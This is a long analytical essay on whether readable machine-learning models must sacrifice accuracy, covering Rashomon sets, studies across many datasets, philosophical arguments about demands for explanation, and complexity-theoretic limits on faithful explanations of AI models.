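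F is the collection of models under consideration, and L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data. f_best is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is how much higher a model's loss can be while the model still counts as good. If the best model misclassifies 27% of borrowers and θ is one percentage point, the set of good models contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 28%.

The larger the set of good models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives an example with 100,000 possible models, of which 1,000 are good and 526 are simple. If the simple models are a random sample of the 100,000, each has a 1% chance of being good. The chance that all 526 are bad is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%, so at least one simple model is almost certainly good. If only 100 of the 100,000 models were good, the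 chance that at least one simple model is good would drop to about 41%.

Semenova and colleagues admit that the random sample is artificial. In practice, the simple models might all be bad. Because of this, the researchers offer a second argument, which assumes that every complicated model has a simple one close to it that makes nearly the same predictions. If so, a large enough Rashomon set must contain simple models. The assumption is plausible for decision trees, because a short tree can often imitate a longer one quite well. Wolfram and Cheng more or less deny it for language models.

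A developer can rarely measure the whole set but can roughly estimate its size by training several standard models. If they all score about the same, as they did on the FICO data, the set is probably large and a search for a readable model is probably worthwhile. Semenova and colleagues also tried increasingly complicated models on 52 public datasets. On each dataset, added complexity reduced the best model's error on the training data at first, but beyond some point it made little difference.

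Rudin attributes these ties largely to noise, meaning that cases with identical data can have different outcomes. Two borrowers may have the same file, but one loses their job and defaults. If 72% of the borrowers with a certain file repay, no model that uses only the file can be right about more than 72% of them. Noise also makes it harder to tell from past loans which model is better. Complicated models fit accidents in the training data and do badly on new borrowers, so developers switch to simpler ones, many of which are about equally good. The real causes of default may still be complicated, but the data are too noisy to reveal them.

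This is also why an opaque model can be harder to explain than to replace. A trained model always gives the same answer for the same file, so its answers contain no noise that a simple explanation could ignore. The explanation has to reproduce all of the model's quirks, including those unrelated to who repays. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in copying an existing model, even if there is none in predicting defaults.

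### When a readability requirement helps and when it hurts

The Rashomon argument gives reasons to expect that a good simple model exists. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, ask what happens to accuracy when someone insists on one. They don't define interpretability. They only assume that someone has sorted the possible models into readable and unreadable ones without looking at the training data. A developer can then choose from all the models or only from the readable ones, and in either case the error has two parts:

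error of the trained model = lowest error any model in the class could have + extra error from learning on limited data

Considering only readable models can't lower the error of the best model available to the developer, and may well raise it. But it often reduces the extra error that comes from learning from limited data, because a smaller class of models offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns. For a class of limited flexibility, a standard bound on this extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

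Suppose the best possible model of any kind misjudges 20% of borrowers and the best readable one misjudges 22%. A small lender has records of only 1,000 loans, so learning adds 6 percentage points of error if the lender considers every kind of model and 1 point if it considers only readable ones. Requiring a readable model therefore lowers the small lender's error from 26% to 23%. A large lender has records of a million loans. If the extra errors shrink in line with the bound, they are about 32 times smaller, and the same requirement raises the large lender's error from about 20.2% to about 22.0%.

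Both sides can therefore be right about their own examples. Requiring a readable model reduces accuracy most when data are plentiful and even the best readable model fits them badly.

A readable model may also be hard to find. Suppose the correct rule for granting a loan has the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of facts that must all be true. No known method can reliably learn a rule in this form in a reasonable time, and computer scientists have proved that none exists unless a widely held conjecture is false. The same rule can also be written as a long list of conditions, each with three parts, which gives identical decisions but is much harder to read. A computer can learn this version efficiently. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are (2 × 20)³ = 64,000 conditions to consider.

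This is similar to Wolfram's 50-row task, where a simple solution existed but training usually missed it. Rudin answers that modern algorithms can solve many practical cases, as CORELS did, and that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model is worse than extra work. But in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those designed to produce especially compact models took much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

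### Comparisons across many datasets

Rudin's examples come mostly from problems that she and her colleagues worked on, so broader comparisons are useful. Many of them test generalised additive models (GAMs), which compute a score by adding up a separate contribution from each fact:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(income) + f₃(debt) + …

Each f is a curve that someone can plot and check. A lender could see, for instance, that the model's estimate of risk falls with age until 40 and then stays flat.

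Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven types of generalized additive model (GAM) with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs covering many settings for each model, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This rules out the claim that interpretable models are always less accurate, but leaves open how often they are.

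INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a study of nearly 100 datasets on subjects such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. On almost 70% of them, a more explainable model could replace an opaque one with no loss of accuracy. On the rest, the switch lost some accuracy. A lender can't assume its own data fall in the larger group, so it has to test both kinds of model. Rudin and colleagues recommend much the same, starting with opaque models to see what accuracy is possible and then trying to match it with a readable one.

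*It's Just Not That Simple*, by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, studied the trade-off between accuracy and explainability in public policy. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), the study found no direct trade-off, but it also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable. The second finding complicates Rudin's argument, because a caseworker may not understand a model that its designers consider readable. If people understand the simple model no better than the opaque one, a rule requiring the simple model may achieve little.

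### Where readable models lost accuracy

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* also describes a comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research. Random forests beat the main readable method by an average of less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. The review calls this penalty limited, but whether it is depends on how close the gaps came to those limits, since the best and worst models on the FICO data differed by only 0.05 in AUC.

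Readable models tend to struggle when facts matter mainly in combination. Suppose a drug is dangerous only for patients who also take a second drug and have weak kidneys. A basic GAM adds up a separate contribution from each of the three facts, so it can't fully represent a danger that appears only when all three are present. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose performance on datasets with many such effects, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when there are few examples. Developers can add terms for pairs of facts and plot each pair as a chart. Terms for three or more facts are harder to plot, and there can be very many of them.

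Combinations matter even more in text. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025) compares readable and opaque models that inferred customers' ratings from their reviews. Performance generally improved as interpretability fell, with some exceptions. One likely reason is that a word's meaning depends on the words around it. A model that only adds up points for each word would probably score "not bad at all" as negative.

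### Foundation models for tables

The models in the FICO comparison each learned from a single table. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that has already learned from a very large number of other tables. When given a new table, it uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of the others, much as a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt.

These models could weaken Rudin's case in two ways. First, membership in the Rashomon set depends on how accurate the best model is, so if a new method does much better than the old ones, models that used to belong no longer do. Noise limits how accurate any model can be, but the tie on the FICO data doesn't prove that any of the models had reached that limit. Second, readable models have an advantage when data are scarce, but a network that has learned from other tables needs less data from the new one,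 so the small lender in the earlier example might no longer be better off with the readable model.

Developers can also use a foundation model to improve a readable one. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to help choose which combinations of facts a GAM should include. People could then read the GAM without understanding the network that helped to build it. This should work well if the network's advantage comes from a few important combinations, but not if it comes from thousands of small ones. Only direct comparisons on the same tables can show how much of the advantage the GAM keeps.

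### From accurate models to good decisions

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argued in 2026 that accuracy alone does not decide outcomes, because people have to oversee automated decisions and answer for them. For example, the COMPAS score does not account for how serious the current offence is, according to Rudin, and many judges may not know this. A judge who assumes that it does might give the offence too little weight. If the model were public and readable, the judge could see that it leaves out the seriousness of the offence.

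Complicated models also give people more chances to make data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the errors are independent, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error. The short CORELS model needs only three entries, which reduces the chance to 3%. Tests on clean data don't reveal this difference.

Rudin's interest in readable models came from a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using electrical records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, accuracy varied by at most 1% between algorithms. When the team showed a readable model to the power company's engineers, the engineers spotted problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) reports that Rudin told the same story in her keynote to the society's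 analytics conference, adding that the opaque models had failed in practice because engineers could not troubleshoot them. However, the team could also have trained an opaque model on the corrected data, so the story shows that a readable model can help people find errors, but not that it remains more accurate once they have fixed them.

Rudin has proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes the price of interpretability as the accuracy lost when no interpretable model is among the accurate ones. Rudin's rule would apply only when that price is zero, so it would not reduce accuracy, though somebody would have to pay for the search for an interpretable model. She also suggested a weaker rule that would require organisations introducing opaque models to report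 how accurate interpretable methods are. Requiring full explainability would be much stricter than either rule, because it would rule out an opaque model however much better it was.

### Images, language and agents

Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language. She attributes this to the lack of noise in the data. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, so a more complicated model can keep getting closer to perfect accuracy. The Rashomon set, the group of models with close to the best accuracy, may then be very small and contain no simple model.

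Noise can't be the whole explanation. Predicting text, a language model's task, is noisy in Rudin's sense because the same opening can continue in many ways, yet large networks do it far better than simple models. The reasoning of Dziugaite and colleagues fits this case better. With so much text to learn from, restricting the model only slightly reduces the error caused by limited data, while the worse fit adds a lot of error.

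Rudin and five co-authors claimed in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that even image recognition can be made interpretable without losing accuracy. One of their examples is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. Such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks they were adapted from. But the comparison happens only at the end, after many ordinary layers have turned the image into numbers. People can see which parts were matched but not why they were scored as similar, and full explainability would require explaining that too.

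In a more recent case from INFORMS, Rudin's team studied an opaque model that predicts breast cancer from mammograms years in advance. They found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, which doctors had not recognised as a warning sign. They then built a much simpler model around those differences, and it performed nearly as well. This is evidence against Cheng's claim that valuable capabilities are exactly the unexplainable ones. The case also suggests that a ban on opaque models could have delayed the discovery, since the team found the signal by studying one.

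Unlike images and text, tabular data are already divided into named facts, such as age or the number of late payments, so a readable model only has to combine them. A language model starts with fragments of text, and an agent that writes software or does research has to work out which facts matter. Success with credit records is therefore weak evidence that a readable system could do such work. Researchers have started to test this directly by building interpretable language models.

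## Opposing views of what explanation requirements do to people

The claim that explanation requirements make people more predictable and easier to control draws heavily on philosophers who wrote about schools, hospitals and arts funding, where officials have long demanded explanations from professionals. But defenders of a right to explanation think people are easier to control when institutions don't explain the decisions they make about them.

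### Professionals who must justify themselves to outsiders

By 2002, British governments were ranking schools, hospitals and universities in league tables and setting them detailed targets. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued that these demands often damaged the work they were supposed to improve. Schools had a reason to pick the exam board with the easiest exams, and hospitals to concentrate on the procedures that shortened waiting lists fastest, even if other patients needed treatment more.

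O'Neill also thought that openness could make people less honest. A head teacher who knows that a reference will become public may write a bland one that leaves out their real opinion. She pointed out that public distrust had grown in the same years as openness, but this is weak evidence that one caused the other. By her own account, the polls mostly record what people tell pollsters, and the same people keep using the hospitals they say they distrust.

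She still wanted professionals to be accountable, but to people with enough time and experience to judge their work. She also wanted the public to get information it could check.

The American philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2022), in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that O'Neill underestimated the harm. Experts often have good reasons that outsiders can't assess. A skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance, from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact, that it needs urgent attention. According to Cheng, developers of expert systems failed to extract this kind of tacit knowledge by interviewing specialists.

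One of Nguyen's examples is the National Endowment for the Arts, the US government body that funds the arts. Critics in Congress accused it of misusing money because the plays it supported did badly at the box office. An organisation in this position has several options:

- Deception: it funds the plays it thinks best and invents reasons that Congress will accept.
- Limitation: it considers only plays that should sell reasonably well, then picks the best of them on artistic merit.
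- Guidance: it picks plays because they will sell.

Deception works only if the overseers can't check, and box-office figures were public. Nguyen therefore expects stricter oversight to push experts towards limitation and guidance, where they stop using some of what they know. He writes that this oversight will "force experts to reason like beginners".

His main concern is lost expertise, but his argument also implies that picking plays for their sales would make the endowment easier to predict and control. Anyone with a sales forecast could guess its choices, and Congress could redirect it by changing the measure. If the endowment instead deceives people by inventing reasons for its choices, those who believe the reasons will probably be worse at guessing what it does next.

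Most of the evidence concerns numerical measures. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied American law schools after a magazine began to rank them. According to Nguyen, they found that administrators at first weighed the rankings against other goals, but within a decade most seemed to treat their rank as the main goal. This is good evidence that a public score can displace people's other goals, but the magazine didn't ask anyone to give reasons for their decisions. Nguyen thinks that having to disclose reasoning is more intrusive than having to disclose results, but most of his cases are about results.

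The history of the US Army Corps of Engineers bears more directly on reasoning. For more than a century, the Corps chose projects by weighing many considerations that it described in words. Then Congress began to oversee it directly, and members accused it of favouring particular places. The Corps responded with cost-benefit analysis, which tends to leave out anything that can't be expressed in money. The historian Theodore Porter's account shows that oversight changed how the engineers reasoned. It is less clear whether their projects got worse, since the old method may have hidden some favouritism.

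Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption, and calls it "rough medicine" that people sometimes need.

### The Go grandmaster

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in 2022 about discussions in which people expect one another to lay out their reasoning. His main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. AlphaGo combines a search through possible sequences of moves, which a person can follow, with a neural network that estimates how promising a position is. That estimate depends on a huge number of earlier games, and it is very hard to say how any one of them contributed.

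If someone demanded reasons for AlphaGo's moves, programmers could have the search find a few sequences in which the network's top-rated move turns out well. These sequences might convince a novice, but they would reveal little about why the network rated the move highly, because the program would have selected them to support the move. Kulveit thinks human minds often work like this, with intuition reaching a conclusion and a separate process producing arguments for it.

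He then imagines a Go grandmaster who has to justify each move to an outsider and play whichever move has the best justification. The grandmaster would become a much weaker player, since much of a master's skill lies in judgements that nobody can put into words.

The invented reasons and the weaker play come from different requirements. A grandmaster who explains each move after playing it can play as well as before, just as explaining a loan model's decisions afterwards leaves the model unchanged. The play gets worse only if the grandmaster chooses moves partly by how well they can be explained. A rule that only requires explanations could still have this effect indirectly, for example if sponsors dropped players whose explanations they found unconvincing.

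Kulveit also worries that people will give up sound intuitions. Suppose someone feels that a strict productivity system would not suit a friend but can't say why. When pressed for a reason, they mention some research they saw on Twitter. The other person replies that the studies are weak, and the first person drops the objection, even though it was never based on those studies. Kulveit would prefer that they say the feeling comes from meeting about a hundred people in similar situations, and that such feelings have been right more than half the time.

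A track record like this lets a listener judge an intuition without understanding it. A bank could keep one for each loan officer by counting how many of their approved borrowers repaid, though it would not learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

Kulveit argues from analogy and his own experience, not from experiments. His position is fairly moderate, since he thinks society as a whole would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning.

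### Stated reasons as commitments

People who give a reason sometimes start to act on it, even if it was not their real reason. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, uses this to answer philosophers who say that AI explanations need be no more faithful than human ones because human decisions are just as opaque.

Those philosophers cite experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter secretly swapped the photos, handed participants the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely explained a choice they had never made.

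Peters notes that when the researchers later showed participants the same pair of faces, the participants kept choosing the one they had defended. In another study, experimenters gave some participants false feedback that reversed their rating of a policy statement. Many accepted the reversed opinion as their own, and the change was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the reversed opinion.

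He thinks social pressure has a similar effect outside the laboratory. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected a candidate for lack of relevant experience. If she then hires someone with no more experience, colleagues will probably call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she sticks to the reason she gave, and her explanation becomes a better guide to her later decisions.

Peters treats this as a merit of human explanation that after-the-fact explanations of AI lack. If a method wrongly reports that a model predicts someone will reoffend because of their age, the report won't cause the model to start using age. This contrast depends partly on the premise, which he grants for the sake of argument, that accurate models have to be opaque. He notes that Rudin disagrees, and the contrast would not apply to her readable models.

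Of these arguments, this one most directly supports the claim that explaining makes people predictable. But the predictable people here are decision-makers, such as recruiters, and job applicants benefit when recruiters apply the same standard to everyone. The experiments also suggest a kind of control that Peters doesn't discuss. Participants ended up with opinions that an experimenter had picked for them, and having to defend them seems to have made the opinions last.

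Choosing between photographs is very different from deciding on loans or jobs, though. Peters notes that people are rarely accused of inconsistency, and infers that they usually live up to their stated reasons. But rejected applicants almost never see the other applications, so a recruiter could be inconsistent for years before anyone complained. Peters also knew of no study that had compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

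### Why people may need explanations to defend themselves

In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge and execute him a year later. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) compares this with a system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate its teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why their colleagues had been fired.

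A teacher who doesn't know the standard can't work towards it or show that the city applied it wrongly. Vredenburgh says such people lack "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. On this view, secrecy gives the institution more control, because people can only guess what is expected of them and have no grounds for objecting.

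Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on this. She holds that something counts as a right only if it protects an important interest, nothing else protects that interest equally well, and the burden it imposes is tolerable. She limits the right to explanation to hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, such as courts, welfare agencies and many employers.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need explanations and not only evidence of wrongdoing, which may be easier to provide. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs that required personality tests. He was qualified for all of them but got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Few applicants have a parent with the legal knowledge to see possible discrimination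 in a "red" score. Most would need the employer to explain why it thought the test was relevant to the job.

She would require institutions to describe their main rules, give the reasons for them, and tell people what generally leads to the outcome they want, which is less than full explainability. For example, the Australian government used an algorithm to look for people who had claimed too much in welfare benefits. The algorithm averaged each person's yearly income over the fortnights of the year, so someone who earned A$26,000 in the first six months and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they were out of work and properly claiming benefits. A person who knows only that the algorithm averages income this way can see why the resulting debt notice is wrong.

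To address gaming, Vredenburgh also wants institutions to explain what causes the outcome they care about, not just which signs of it they measure. A lender would tell people what helps borrowers repay, so those who followed the advice would become more likely to repay as well as getting higher scores.

Vredenburgh's proposal is less convincing for opaque models. She suggests that institutions could keep using a complex model and explain it with a simpler one that gives similar answers. But as Rudin argued, a simplified copy must be wrong about some people, and Vredenburgh says that false explanations are useless or harmful. An applicant given a false explanation could spend two years fixing the wrong problem, and might have been better off with no explanation.

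Both sides agree that people change their behaviour to fit the rules they know. Critics call this control, while Vredenburgh sees the ability to do it as part of the freedom to plan. They disagree about whether people can also challenge the rules and help to write them. An explanation that only helps people comply doesn't enable them to do either.

Other philosophers doubt that there is such a right. According to MINT Research, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argued in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Elanor Taylor argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023) that automated systems may be unable to supply the kind of explanations people want, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. An audit of outcomes could have shown that Australia's algorithm was sending out many false debt notices,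 but it would not have told a particular person how to contest theirs.

### Explanations that leave people dependent

Zeynep Pamuk (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, agrees that governments owe people explanations of algorithmic decisions, but argues that the usual kinds can give officials and experts more power over them. She first criticizes counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what they would have to change to get a different decision.

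Some child protection agencies in the US use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines such a system telling parents what they must do to keep their child, such as keep the house clean, stop drinking, get mental health treatment or move to a new home. Parents would have little choice but to obey, and no way to find out why these changes matter. The explanation would help them keep their child, but it would also let the state direct their private lives.

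Many different changes could reverse a decision, but existing methods usually find only a few of them. Whoever designs the method therefore influences which changes people make. For instance, a system could recommend the smallest change to the data even if a larger one would be easier for the family.

Pamuk also argues that people who follow the advice become "better subjects of the algorithm", because their compliance reinforces its patterns and makes it more accurate. This is plausible if the advice makes children safer. But if parents merely learn to turn up on time for appointments, punctuality will be a weaker sign of how they treat their children, and the predictions may get worse.

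Pamuk's criticism matters for existing law, since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests that counterfactual information may be enough to satisfy the GDPR. But parents who got no explanation would be even worse off, because they would face the same threat of losing their child and would have to guess how to prevent it. Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual increases what people can achieve. Part of her complaint is that automation removes the caseworker, whom parents could question and argue with.

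Disclosing much more about the model has a different drawback, which is that most people can't interpret technical details and need experts to select and simplify them. Those experts often work for the companies that built the systems, and they can mislead officials as well as the public. Full explainability would avoid this only if "humanly understandable" meant understandable to the parents themselves, and not just to a specialist they would have to rely on.

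Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system: why they set it up, what they designed it to optimise, and who gains and loses from it. One of her cases is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. It uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for groups the US classes as terrorist. According to news reports, there were 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half.

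If the department published the phrases that count most heavily against a student, students would know what not to write, and the government would have a very effective way to control what they say. But keeping the list secret may restrict them even more, because a cautious student might stop posting about politics altogether. Pamuk's kind of justification would require the government to defend the policy, which neither publishing the list nor keeping it secret does. A student whose visa the department revoked by mistake would still need to know the reasons in their own case, so a justification of the system could not replace individual explanations.

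### From demands on people to demands on machines

O'Neill, Nguyen and Kulveit all write about demands on people, and Kulveit uses AlphaGo mainly as a model of human intuition. Nguyen also discusses one algorithm, the COMPAS score used in American courts, and thinks transparency is particularly justified there because its developers had to choose between different ideas of fairness, and experts in machine learning are not experts in fairness.

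A head teacher writes a blander reference because of who might read it. A trained loan model gives an applicant the same score whether or not anyone will ask for an explanation. The arguments can therefore apply to machines only through the people who build, use or face them. For developers to respond as O'Neill's and Nguyen's professionals do, three things must be true:

- The model does something useful that outsiders can't follow. Rudin's comparisons suggest that this is often false for tabular data, but it is more plausible for language.
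- The people who judge the explanations can't tell a faithful one from one that merely sounds good.
- Developers lose customers or legal approval when those people dislike an explanation.

Under these conditions, developers might deceive people by attaching pleasing but false explanations to their models. They might also limit themselves to models whose reasons look respectable, which would reduce capability if better models were available. Regulators could make both less likely by having independent specialists test whether explanations are faithful. This would resemble the accountability O'Neill recommended.

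Explanation requirements can also affect the behaviour of people who don't build AI systems, by at least three routes:

- Adaptation: people who learn the rule change what they do to get a better result. A borrower who finds out that late payments count against them starts paying on time.
- Reason-giving: people who take part in a decision have to state their reasons, and then hide them, restrict themselves to presentable ones or try to live up to them.
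- Deference: people accept an explanation and do what it recommends. A loan officer might approve a refusal because the stated reason sounds sensible.

Even without AI, people can adapt their behaviour in response to a published scorecard or a rumour about how a bank makes decisions. Vredenburgh and Pamuk mostly discuss this kind of adaptation. A field experiment with phone users in Kenya measured how people respond to a disclosed rule, and research on the "AI assessment effect" suggests that people may also adapt merely because they believe AI is judging them.

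Whether people give reasons depends on how an institution divides work between people and machines. Suppose a bank makes loan officers write a justification when they overrule the model but not when they agree with it. An officer with a good hunch that she can't put into words will tend to go along with the model, and anyone who knows the model's scores will be able to predict her decisions. This could happen whether the model is opaque or readable. The bank could reduce the effect by also asking for reasons when officers agree with the model.

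Deference gives influence to whoever produces the explanation. Peters warns that people may trust the reasons an AI system gives because they are used to humans, who usually try to act consistently with what they have said. Some experiments on overreliance test how often people follow bad advice that comes with an explanation, and other experiments test whether people learn anything from the explanation. Full explainability might reduce deference, since a complete and faithful account would let the loan officer catch the model's mistakes if she took the time to check it.

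## What the mathematical limits on explanation show

A complete and faithful explanation of a model would help a loan officer catch its mistakes only if it were short enough to read. Two recent papers prove limits on how short such an explanation can be. Both rely on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

### The shortest program

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a row of 10,000 ones, which has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. The digits of π also have low complexity, because a short program can produce any number of them. The results of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly have no short program, so a program that prints them has to contain them in full.

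That last method works for any string of bits, so a string's complexity can never be much greater than its own length. Most strings come close to this limit. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 2^k strings of n bits can be printed by a program more than k bits shorter than the string. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

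Changing the programming language changes the Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A bigger problem is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but usually nobody can tell whether a shorter description exists.

The measure also excludes a program's running time. Rule 30, Wolfram's example of a process with no known shortcut, has very low complexity because the rule fits on one line.

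### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies this measure to AI. A model is a function f that gives an output for every possible input, and K(f) is the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs. An explanation is another function, g, that approximates f and is simple enough for people to understand. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem is:

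if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that g agrees with f on every input.
2. Then the shortest program for g also computes f.
3. The shortest program for f can't be longer than that one, so K(f) is at most K(g).
4. This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler than f, so the two must disagree somewhere.

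Rudin made much the same point, without the mathematics, about after-the-fact explanations. The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition, and it does not show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong.

The theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model's behaviour, which may be much shorter than the file of weights. A network with a billion weights has a one-line explanation if it approves every loan. But a short program can also do little to explain a model's decisions. If a Go-playing model starts from a fixed random seed and learns only by playing against itself, the rules of Go, the training code and the seed are enough to reproduce it exactly. Its complexity is therefore fairly low, but nobody would learn why it made a particular move by reading the rules, code and seed.

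Rao also derives a minimum worst-case error for explanations that are too simple. Worst-case error is the largest error on any input, so a single wrong output is enough to reach the minimum. If a model only approves or refuses loans, an explanation that is wrong about one applicant in a million has the same worst-case error as one that is wrong about everybody.

### A rule with a thousand exceptions

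Suppose a lender records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which makes 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible files. Its model follows a short rule, refusing anyone with both a recent missed payment and high debts and approving everyone else, except in 1,000 files scattered at random, where it does the opposite. The short rule still matches the model's decision on about 99.9% of the possible files.

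An exact explanation has to identify the exceptions as well. Each file takes 20 bits to specify, so a plain list takes 20,000 bits. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves about 8,500 bits:

log₂(number of ways to choose 1,000 files from 2^20) ≈ 11,500 bits

Because the exceptions are random, there is almost certainly no way to describe them in many fewer bits than this.

The theorem holds here, since any explanation much shorter than 11,500 bits is wrong about at least one file. But the number of mistakes falls gradually as the explanation gets longer. The rule alone might take a few hundred bits, and it is wrong about only 1,000 files in a million. Adding about 5,100 bits to list 400 of those exceptions would reduce the mistakes to 600.

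Whether the rule is enough depends on what the exceptions are. If they are accidents of training, the lender would do better to drop them and use the rule as its model. If they reflect real differences between borrowers, the model is less accurate without them, but a loan officer can look up one file in the list of exceptions without reading the rest. Grünwald and Vitányi similarly divide astronomical records into a regular part, which the law of gravitation describes, and a remainder made up of measurement errors. Astronomers can understand an orbit without being able to derive those errors.

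The exceptions could also matter most. Suppose a dishonest programmer made the model approve one particular combination of facts. Describing that combination adds only about 20 bits to the explanation, and an explanation that omits it is still correct for more than 99.9999% of files. But an auditor looking for fraud would need those 20 bits. An explanation's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it covers the inputs people care about.

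### Explaining one applicant at a time

A refused applicant mainly needs an explanation that is right about their own file and others like it. Rao defines a local explanation as one that only has to match the model near a given input. Near that input, the best local explanation of a given length is at least as accurate as the best global one of the same length, because the global one can also be used as a local explanation.

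Rao then estimates how long explanations have to be for smooth models, whose output changes by at most L when the input moves by one unit. One way to explain such a model is to divide the inputs into boxes and give one answer for each box. If the desired accuracy requires dividing each fact's range into ten bands, a model that uses two facts needs 100 boxes and a model that uses ten needs 10 billion.

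This shows that an explanation of that length is enough, not that every model needs one that long. Rao also gives a lower limit, but it can't hold for every smooth model, since a model that gives everyone the same score is smooth and has a one-line explanation. Real data may also need far fewer boxes. In Rao's example, each case has 1,000 measurements but the data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, so the number of boxes grows with the tenth power of the accuracy required rather than the thousandth.

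For local explanations, Rao claims that the length grows only in proportion to log(Lr/δ), where r is the radius of the neighbourhood and δ is the largest acceptable error. The proof works if the neighbourhood is so small that the model's output barely changes within it. Suppose a credit score moves by at most one point for every €200 of income, and an error of five points is acceptable. If nothing else in the file changes, "the score is about 620" is accurate enough for any income within €1,000 of the applicant's.

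For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides each one into pieces but doesn't count the bits needed to store an answer for each piece, so it doesn't establish the claim. The neighbourhoods it does cover are too small to help the applicant much. Someone who has been refused wants to know what would change the score, not that it stays about the same for nearly identical files.

The time needed to compute an explanation is a separate issue from its length. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) analyses how much computation local and global explanations take for several types of model, including neural networks. There is often a strict gap in computational complexity between the two, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

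### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Rao's theorem doesn't mention how well the model performs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add performance and prove that four conditions can't all hold at once:

- The AI works in a complex environment.
- It performs well.
- People can understand the explanation of its behaviour.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

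They don't try to define understanding. They assume only that an explanation must be short for people to understand it, and prove that it can't be short if the other three conditions hold. The proof rests on an inequality that applies to every input x and every possible output y:

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives output y for input x. Perplexity is 1/Q(y|x), so it is low when the AI assigns a high probability to the correct output. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its logarithm, the first term of the inequality, is 3 bits.

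The explanation e covers what the AI does with input x. It has |e| characters, each of which takes up to L bits. To be completely faithful, it must let a fixed program calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. C(y|x), the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of y given x, is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. The constant c is the same for every AI, input and output.

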